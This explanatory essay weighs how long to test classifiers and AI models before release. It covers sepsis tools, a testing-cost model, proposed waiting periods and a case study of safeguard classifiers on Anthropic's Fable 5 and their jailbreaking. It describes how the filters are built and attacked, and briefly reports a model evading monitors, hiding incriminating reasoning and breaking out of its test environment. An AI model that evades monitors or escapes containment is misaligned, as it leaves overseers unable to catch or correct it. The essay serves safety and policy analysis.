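A hospital in Michigan that copied MetroHealth's threshold would catch well under 60% of its cases. Each hospital therefore needs to check the program on its own patients, ideally before doctors see any alerts. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* also found that several of Epic's prediction tools were less accurate in outside studies than Epic had reported, and that their accuracy varied widely between sites.

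### When correction works and when it comes too late

Correction works best when the developer soon learns which decisions were wrong, the damage in the meantime is small or repairable, and the developer can change or withdraw every copy of the system. A spam filter meets these conditions fairly well, because users report bad decisions within hours and the provider can update the filter for everyone.

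Many medical classifiers do not meet the first condition. *Validation is not enough* (2026) notes that true outcomes can take from hours to months to arrive, and recommends watching for early warnings that do not depend on them. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests tracking an earlier outcome. For example, if a program predicts whether patients will survive 30 days, a hospital could check how well it predicts survival to day five.

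Sometimes the true outcome is never known. A bank that refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A medical alert can also change the outcome it predicted, a problem that Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) study in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and a program flags 60 of them. If doctors respond and prevent sepsis in 30 of those 60, the records will show 70 cases, of which the program flagged 30. It will appear to catch 43% of cases instead of 60%. If the program is then retrained on these records, the 30 patients whose sepsis was prevented will be counted as never having been at risk.

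The distortion can also make a program look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so an alert that prompted those orders could help get the patient counted as a case. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small in their study.

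Even quick detection cannot undo some harm. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality, and retraining a program does not help patients it has already missed. Similarly, the GPT-4o rollback could not reverse what people had already done on the model's advice. OpenAI quickly took down the results that its long-running model had posted publicly, but other participants in the same coding contest had already copied the method.

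A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did for a time with Claude Fable 5. This is no longer possible once people have downloaded the model's weights. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this reason in July 2025 for delaying a model whose weights the company planned to publish. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Altman wrote, as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Staged release can still help if the developer publishes weaker models first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but no stage can be undone. Tests before release therefore also have to cover what people could turn the model into by training it further.

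A small first release is less informative when people may attack the classifier. A random 1% of users may include hardly any skilled attackers, and an attacker who finds a flaw may wait to exploit it until the system is more widely used.

Attackers also learn from whatever the developer releases, including its defences. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it also published a classifier that detected about 95% of the model's text. The classifier was meant to help researchers, but OpenAI acknowledged that anyone with a copy could use it to get better at evading detection. Monitoring can also become less effective as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to, and was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

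## How long to test: weighing delay against harm

Each week of testing gives a developer another chance to find a serious flaw, but it also delays a system that would help people. A short calculation can weigh the benefit of more testing against the harm of delay. The calculation also makes it easier to compare arguments about how long to test, because people who disagree often assume different values for the same few quantities.

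### A model of testing time

Suppose that a new system has a serious flaw with probability q. Finding the flaw after release does extra harm h, compared with finding it before, and each week of delay costs c. If T weeks of testing find the flaw with probability 1 − e^(−T/τ), the expected cost is

c·T + q·h·e^(−T/τ).

The number τ measures how slowly testing works. With τ = 4 weeks, four weeks of testing would find the flaw 63% of the time, eight weeks 86% and twelve weeks 95%. Each week has the same 22% chance of finding a flaw that earlier weeks missed, so an extra week becomes less valuable as it becomes less likely that a flaw remains. The developer should stop when another week would cost more than the harm it would prevent, which happens at

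T = τ · ln(q·h / (c·τ)),

or at zero if that is negative. The table uses q = 0.2, τ = 4 and c = 1, so it measures every cost in weeks of delay.

| Extra harm if found after release (h) | Best testing time | Chance of releasing with the flaw | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with the best testing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 50 | 3.7 weeks | 8% | 10 | 7.7 |
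| 500 | 12.9 weeks | 0.8% | 100 | 16.9 |

Making the harm ten times as large adds only about nine weeks of testing. Nobody knows q or h precisely, but bad guesses change the result fairly little, since doubling either one adds just 2.8 weeks.

### Faster correction and attackers

Faster correction lowers h. Suppose a flaw does 50 units of harm each week it stays in use. If the developer would need ten weeks to notice and fix it, h is 500 and the developer should test for almost 13 weeks. If better monitoring cut the ten weeks to one, h would be 50 and less than four weeks of testing would be enough. OpenAI began withdrawing its faulty GPT-4o update within days, while many hospitals were still using Epic's original sepsis program years after outsiders had shown its weaknesses. By this reasoning, the sepsis program needed much longer testing.

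Attackers raise q because they can make a flaw serious even if ordinary users would almost never trigger it. With h = 500, raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 lengthens the best testing time from 12.9 to 18.4 weeks.

Attacks can also be harder to test for, which raises τ and can either lengthen or shorten the best testing time. With q = 0.2 and h = 500, doubling τ to 8 weeks lengthens it to about 20 weeks. With h = 50, the same doubling shortens it from 3.7 weeks to 1.8, and once τ reaches 10 weeks, testing finds too little to be worth the delay.

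The formula assumes that enough testing would eventually find any flaw, which is too optimistic when attackers can invent new methods. Suppose testing could find only half of the serious flaws. With h = 500, the developer should then stop after about 10 weeks, and the expected harm at release would be 54 instead of 4. More testing would hardly reduce that harm. The developer would have to limit the damage in other ways, such as by making the first release smaller, or not release the system at all.

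### The cost of waiting: driverless cars and drugs

Delay can cost lives. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research organisation, estimated how many for driverless cars. They simulated 500 possible futures, two of which RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes in detail:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
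| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average driver | nearly perfect |
| Year the cars are nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths, or 26,000 for each year of delay. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 futures, and in the short term in most of them.

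The result depends on how the cars improve. In the table, cars in use become nearly perfect five years before the cars that developers hold back. *The Enemy of Good*, the full report, assumes that large safety gains are hard to achieve before the cars are on the road. If developers could make the same progress in a few years with test fleets and simulations, waiting would do far less harm.

Kalra and Groves also give a reason not to release at the first opportunity, since a crash by even a relatively safe car could provoke a backlash that stops the whole industry. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Kalra's spouse ran a driverless vehicle company at the time, although RAND states that this did not influence the report, which was peer reviewed.

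A regulator would also struggle to apply the 10% threshold, since test-driving alone cannot measure a fatality rate that precisely before release. Neither scenario includes a staged release, which is how Waymo introduced its driverless cars. It began with taxis in a few cities, which let it learn some things from use while exposing far fewer people to an early flaw.

Drug regulators face a similar choice. They can approve a drug that does not work or reject one that does, and a stricter standard of evidence makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. By convention, the standard is one that an ineffective drug would pass only 2.5% of the time. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated which standard would do the least expected harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had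 no good treatment, that standard would let an ineffective drug pass 24% to 28% of the time. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the figure was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the convention.

These results depend on the severity of the disease. Patients who will soon die without a new drug lose much more if the regulator rejects one that works than if it approves one that does not.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same logic to AI models, where releasing an unsafe model may be much worse than delaying a safe one. If it is 100 times as bad, a regulator should allow release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. If the odds start out even, reaching that threshold takes at least 915 test inputs without a failure for a harm rate of one in 100, and 92,097 for a rate of one in 10,000.

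### Harm that cannot be undone

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, gives two examples in Business & Finance, both invented by Thomas Midgley Jr. A lead additive made engines run better but poisoned people, and a chemical made refrigeration practical but released chlorofluorocarbons. Governments eventually banned both.

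In the testing formula, h grows as a technology spreads. This is a reason to find flaws early, but Collingridge argues that early testing may not reveal them.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, show when this justifies slow adoption. In their model, each sector of an economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. Let μ be the probability that a disaster will happen, given that none has happened yet. As time passes without one, μ falls at the rate

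λ·μ·(1 − μ),

where 1/λ is the average time a disaster would take to appear if one is coming. If μ starts at 20% and that average is ten years, μ falls to 8.4% after ten quiet years and 3.3% after twenty. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and add others as μ falls.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage a technology does grows with its abilities, so faster improvement can justify slower adoption. Suppose people count next year's damage as 5% less than this year's. Damage that starts at 1 a year and grows by 3% a year then has a total present value of 50. If it grows by 4%, the total is 100. The benefits grow too, but a short delay loses only a small part of them.

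This argument requires some chance that a sector cannot switch back, because the expected loss from switching in the model is proportional to that chance. If the chance were zero, every sector should switch as soon as the new technology became more productive. The argument also assumes that people learn about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces that second assumption. Some harms appear only in use, and Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples. In Gans's two-period model, wide use produces a benefit b per period. With probability μ, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The more people use the technology in the first period, the likelier they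 are to discover the damage. If they can then stop using it, full adoption at the start is worth

(b − μ·d) + δ·(1 − μ)·b.

The first part is the expected result of the first period. The second is the benefit of continuing if the technology proves harmless, multiplied by δ because it comes later. With b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, full adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 49%. Without the chance to learn, the limit would be 33%. People should therefore sometimes adopt a technology they expect to do more harm than good in the first period, because of what they will learn.

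If adoption is irreversible, starting at full adoption is best only when the chance of harm is below 21%. When the chance is 30%, the best starting level is about 59% of full adoption.

A misuse filter that a company runs on its own computers is close to Gans's reversible case. Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights, because that can't be undone.

Attackers complicate Gans's argument, because it treats a period without visible harm as good news, and they may simply be waiting for wider use.

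### What people do during the delay

Delay reduces risk only if somebody uses the time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this point about AI development as a whole in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He believes researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two, spent on safety work, could greatly reduce the risk.

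Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds the same condition into a model of AI development. In the model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of ability by 64%. This figure was fitted to other forecasters' judgements, not measured. If safety research didn't reduce the danger, slowing down could raise the risk, because the world would spend longer with dangerous systems that weren't getting safer.

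A delay can also give defenders a head start. A powerful model may help software companies find and repair weaknesses, but it also helps attackers find them. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a race. The defender has to find the weakness, write a repair, test it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only a working attack. Giving both sides the better model at once can leave the defender no better off, but early access gives the defender a temporary advantage. For example, Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 weaknesses in Firefox before Anthropic released the model publicly.

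In this model, the best head start is shorter when delay costs the company more and longer when the new model is a bigger improvement. Landolt and colleagues asked a panel of language models to estimate how much each new model helps either side, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than any exact number of weeks.

Holding a model back gives less protection if attackers can get a similar one elsewhere, and it also delays defenders who don't have early access. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) therefore counts harm that occurs before release as well as after.

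### Competition between developers

A company that decides for itself how long to test will usually stop too soon, because it bears only part of the harm from a flaw and may lose customers to competitors if it delays. Suppose h is 500, but the company bears only a third of that harm, and competition doubles its cost of delay. The company's best testing time is 5.7 weeks instead of 12.9. The expected harm to everyone at release is 24 after 5.7 weeks of testing, compared with 4 after 12.9 weeks. With the original cost of delay, a company that bore less than 4% of the harm would do best not to test at all.

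Gan estimates how large this effect could be among leading AI companies. In the model, three competing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%. According to Gan, the companies hurry because each wants to win the market and ignores the risk to the others. If one company slows down alone, its competitors slow down only partly, so most of the benefit is lost.

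These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of competition between the companies at whatever level would make them put half of their computing power into research, rather than measuring it. If the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, or the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no level of competition produces that choice.

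*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a simplified game in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe choice. Company boards face different incentives from players in an experiment, but the result suggests the company in second place may be under the most pressure to cut testing short.

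Competition can also improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies take an interest in a safety practice after recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. Amodei accepts that this works best for a leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that improving safety this way while speeding up the field is not worthwhile if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate.

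In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slower pace. Voluntary agreements also do not necessarily limit the speed of development. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord contains no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI.

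### Harm to people who did not choose the risk

A patient can accept a new drug's risks in return for a possible cure, but a pedestrian has no such choice about a driverless car, and neither does someone whose bank account a criminal empties with the help of an AI model.

The number of lives saved doesn't show who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers in a city would kill 1,000 people, and driverless cars would kill 900. The city is safer, but some of the 900 would have lived if people had kept driving. One view is that only the total matters, since everyone's risk was lower before anyone knew who would die. Another is that a company may not expose people to a new danger without their agreement, even if it removes a larger one. On that view, the company should give extra weight to harm it imposes on others, which increases h and lengthens testing. But delay also harms people who had no say,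 including those killed by human drivers in the meantime.

Making the company pay for the harm to others would bring its choice closer to the public's. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector could in theory correct the problem completely. If regulators cannot set separate taxes, they can help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. Lawsuits can also make companies pay, but Amodei and Mowshowitz both think that liability alone cannot ensure safety. One reason is that a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

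### Fixed waiting periods

A rule can set a minimum wait for everyone instead of leaving each company to work out its own. Some companies already set a minimum wait for software they download from public collections, where attackers occasionally slip harmful code into a new version. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a system that blocks most new packages for seven days to give others time to discover malicious ones. In its first twelve days, the system refused 71 downloads, and all the ones Jurković checked were normal.

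Such a wait does little harm because a week-old package is usually good enough and other people are using the new one in the meantime. If everybody waited, fewer users would be there to notice a problem. Waiting also delays repairs. Two Netflix engineers make this objection to blanket freezes on software releases in *The Freeze Paradox* (QCon San Francisco, 2026). During a freeze, faults stay in place and security fixes wait, and afterwards a backlog of changes arrives all at once.

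Developers may have to delay an AI model's internal use, as well as its public release, to test it. A company can use a new model for its own research months before customers see it, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that this internal use could cause serious harm. The model could pursue aims its developers did not intend, staff could misuse it, or thieves could steal its weights. OpenAI's long-running model broke out of its test environment during internal use.

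In November 2026, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong put forward a detailed rule. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that it should work as follows:

1. During training, the company regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. For each one it wants to use, it files a short digital fingerprint of the exact weights with an auditor.
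2. For a set number of days after that, the company may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.
3. The rule covers a family of models once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. Models below a certain level of ability are exempt.
4. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for example if it could stop a harmful model that is already doing damage.

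Under the proposal, companies can keep training the next checkpoint during the wait, because a ban would lead them to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

Later that month, Amodei suggested a related rule that would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

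How much testing fits into these periods depends on how quickly problems appear. For comparison, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes a 2025 European code of practice that describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The table applies the testing formula to each period, first for flaws that testers find fairly quickly (τ = 4 weeks) and then for flaws that take much longer to find (τ = 20 weeks).

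| Waiting period | Flaws found, τ = 4 weeks | Flaws found, τ = 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 30% | 7% |
| 14 days | 39% | 10% |
| 20 business days | 63% | 18% |
| 60 days | 88% | 35% |
| 90 days | 96% | 47% |

Problems involving long tasks, memory or large groups of AI agents may well belong in the right-hand column. They are a reason annawang gives for waiting longer as models improve.

One objection is that no single testing period suits every system. In the model at the start of this section, the best testing time ranged from nothing to almost 13 weeks. But in the examples below, testing too little is a worse mistake than testing too much. When h is 20 and no testing is best, a four-week rule would raise the expected loss from 4 to 5.5. When h is 500, stopping after four weeks instead of 13 would raise it from 16.9 to 40.8. This supports a long minimum wait for the most dangerous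 systems and an exemption for the rest, much as annawang proposes.

A company could also sit out the period without testing seriously. The alternative is to hold a system back until the company has shown that it is safe, but then somebody has to judge the evidence, which is harder than checking whether 60 days have passed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but doubts that it could avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

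Critics who want to slow AI development object that these waits are too short. Lifland's group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate similar delays for superintelligence, 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day one. They say the delays would be this short because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both groups' estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The objection matters less if the wait is meant to find flaws in a particular model, since a short delay to the whole field can still allow a useful test.

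*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying public release can backfire unless development and internal use are delayed too. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for four months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel fears that companies will increasingly keep their best models to themselves, because using them for research is worth more than selling access and attracts less public anger.

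AdamYedidia (2026) explains in *Dwarkesh on public model release* that Patel therefore wants the 60 days to start only when the public gets the model. Patel argues that releasing a powerful model to customers is risky, but less risky than letting it build its successor, so a company that does not trust its safeguards enough to release a model should not let it build the next one. AdamYedidia finds this largely convincing but doubts that a trouble-free public release is strong evidence that a model can safely do AI research. Customers mostly give a model different work, and they may never create the conditions in which it would fail.

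## Misuse filters on AI models: the Fable 5 case

AI companies use safeguard classifiers to stop people from misusing their models. These classifiers check requests, the model's answers or both, and block those they classify as dangerous. Someone who wants a blocked answer can look for a jailbreak, an input that gets past the safeguards. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a reported jailbreak led the US government to put export controls on the model. Anthropic then took it offline for everyone.

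### How a safeguard classifier works

Anthropic's current filters grew out of a design that Sharma, Tong and colleagues presented in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In that design, two language models retrained as classifiers monitor the main model. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it and, after every word or word fragment, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

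The researchers made most of the training data with other AI models:

1. They wrote a constitution, a list in plain English of what the model may and may not help with. It might permit recipes for mustard, for example, and forbid recipes for mustard gas.
2. A language model that had not learned to refuse wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Programs translated and reworded these examples, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks.
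4. A language model invented further attacks.
5. The researchers trained the classifiers on all of this, together with ordinary harmless requests.

To change what the filter covers, a developer edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains.

In a contest to break the first prototype, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Some extracted answers to several of the questions, but nobody found the universal jailbreak they were looking for, a single method that works on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it too strict to sell.

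An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much more practical. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They raised computing costs by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 sampled, which could be due to chance. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the prototype's wider constitution, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, so covering more subjects means blocking more harmless requests.

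In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind for a week, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic pointed out that the test was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough and the company did not update the classifiers during the week.

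The programmer Simon Willison criticised the focus on universal jailbreaks, since a method that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose that focus because a beginner trying to make a weapon needs correct help at many steps. If a jailbreak gives a usable answer 60% of the time and the task has ten independent steps, the chance of getting usable answers for all ten is 0.6%. The argument is weaker for an expert who is stuck on one step, and for computer attacks, where a single flaw in the right program may be enough.

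### The base-rate problem

Harmful requests are so rare that most of the requests blocked by even an accurate filter will be harmless. Suppose 10 million requests include 100 harmful ones, and a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. It will block 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 500 will be harmful.

If a share π of requests is harmful, and the filter blocks a share d of harmful requests and a share f of harmless ones, the harmful share of everything it blocks is

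πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Raising d from 99% to 100% would catch one more harmful request in the example but would not reduce the 50,000 false alarms. The table shows the effect of changing f instead. The 44% is the prototype's refusal rate, and 0.05% is the rate Anthropic later reached.

| Harmless requests blocked | False alarms in 10 million requests | Blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
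| 44% | 4.4 million | 1 in 44,000 |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 1 in 506 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1 in 52 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1 in 2 |

A filter can be worth having even if nearly all its alarms are false. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it blocks 505 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches. It is still worth using if missing a harmful request does more than 505 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one, which is surely true of requests for help with a weapon. But a company that closed a customer's account after one alarm would be wrong about 500 times for each time it was right.

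Repeated alarms are much stronger evidence of misuse than a single alarm. If false alarms occurred at random, the chance of a harmless user getting five or more in 20 requests would be about 1 in 22 million. But false alarms cluster, because a biology teacher or a security engineer routinely asks borderline questions. One reason to monitor a customer's whole history is that an attacker who rewords a request many times will also set off repeated alarms, and could otherwise keep trying.

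### Screening in two stages

Checking every request with a large classifier takes a lot of computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs less because it screens in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple calculation on signals the main model already produces while writing its answer. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together, and the system then combines the two scores. A false alarm from the probe usually leads only to a second check, so the probe can be oversensitive without annoying users.

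The researchers compared this system with three others. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
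| One classifier for request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic says that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the main model, and that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%. The saving in compute is clear, but the size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. The 87% figure compares 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025. Compared with the older system's 0.073% in the table, the drop is only about a third.

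The gain in security is also less certain than the test results suggest. If the final system had been no more secure than the older one, its testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The results also depend on the testers' skill. No participant in the paid contest found a universal jailbreak for the system with a small classifier followed by a larger one, but experts outside the contest found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

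### The launch of Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of companies that maintain important software. It considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release and, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. On 9 June it released a successor in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to the trusted companies, while Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went to everyone.

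Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the system notified the user. This fallback makes a false positive less harmful, because most people still get a useful answer. When the classifiers work, it also limits help with flagged requests to what Opus 4.8 can provide. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking skill.

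Anthropic chose to block a lot of harmless work. In its launch announcement, it said the safeguards were stricter than ideal and took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate differed greatly between users. A biologist would trigger the filter with most professional questions, while somebody drafting contracts might never notice it. Users soon complained that the filters were too broad.

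Before the launch, Anthropic's own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. An outside contest of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. One outside tester tried harmful single requests, with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. However, the UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing. Anthropic disclosed this and wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make them so slow and costly to find that it could detect an attack before anyone used it widely. For that purpose, it began keeping all customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days.

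Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in its safeguards. The tests supported the claim that Fable 5 was harder to break than earlier models, but they could not show how long it would resist attacks once many more people could try.

### The directive of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak within two days of the launch and reported it to Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials on Thursday 11 June. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models.

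Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of the next day. An official said that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat.

Just after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required it to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules treat sharing a technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered many of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. According to Herrera and Nolan,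 the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

In the talks that followed, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts replied that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that there is no known technical fix. Two decades of research on adversarial examples support their view. A filter that blocked every request would meet the officials' demand, but any filter that allows useful requests has to distinguish them from harmful ones, and attackers can look for requests that it misclassifies.

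### Was the government right to step in?

The government's case rests on the model behind the filter, Mythos, which officials regarded as more dangerous than any other company's model. They wanted time to strengthen the government's own defences before the public got anything as powerful. A bypass that at first exposes only minor abilities may lead to a serious one, and nobody could be sure within a day how far this one went. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said there would have been no order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the report as an isolated finding.

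Officials also had older reasons for distrust. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to about 50 more organisations than the government had approved, including a telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off that company's access when asked. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may have affected when the order was issued more than whether it was issued. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over military use of its models, which led some observers to wonder whether the order was really about Fable 5.

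Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor software flaws that were already public, and that other companies' models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that withdrawing a model for this would set a standard that would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and open legal process based on technical facts.

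Most outside security experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response was far out of proportion to it, and that defenders need AI models to do the kind of work the report described. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Its organiser, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, argued that freely available Chinese models were not far behind, so the order mainly took a tool away from American defenders. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the order was also on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed export controls for publicly available AI services.

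These experts were not all neutral. Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and many of the signatories presumably wanted the model for their own work. But others can check their main claim. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, this jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, though that does not resolve the government's worry about future jailbreaks.

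### The return on 1 July

The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 went back on sale the next day, after about two and a half weeks off the market. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

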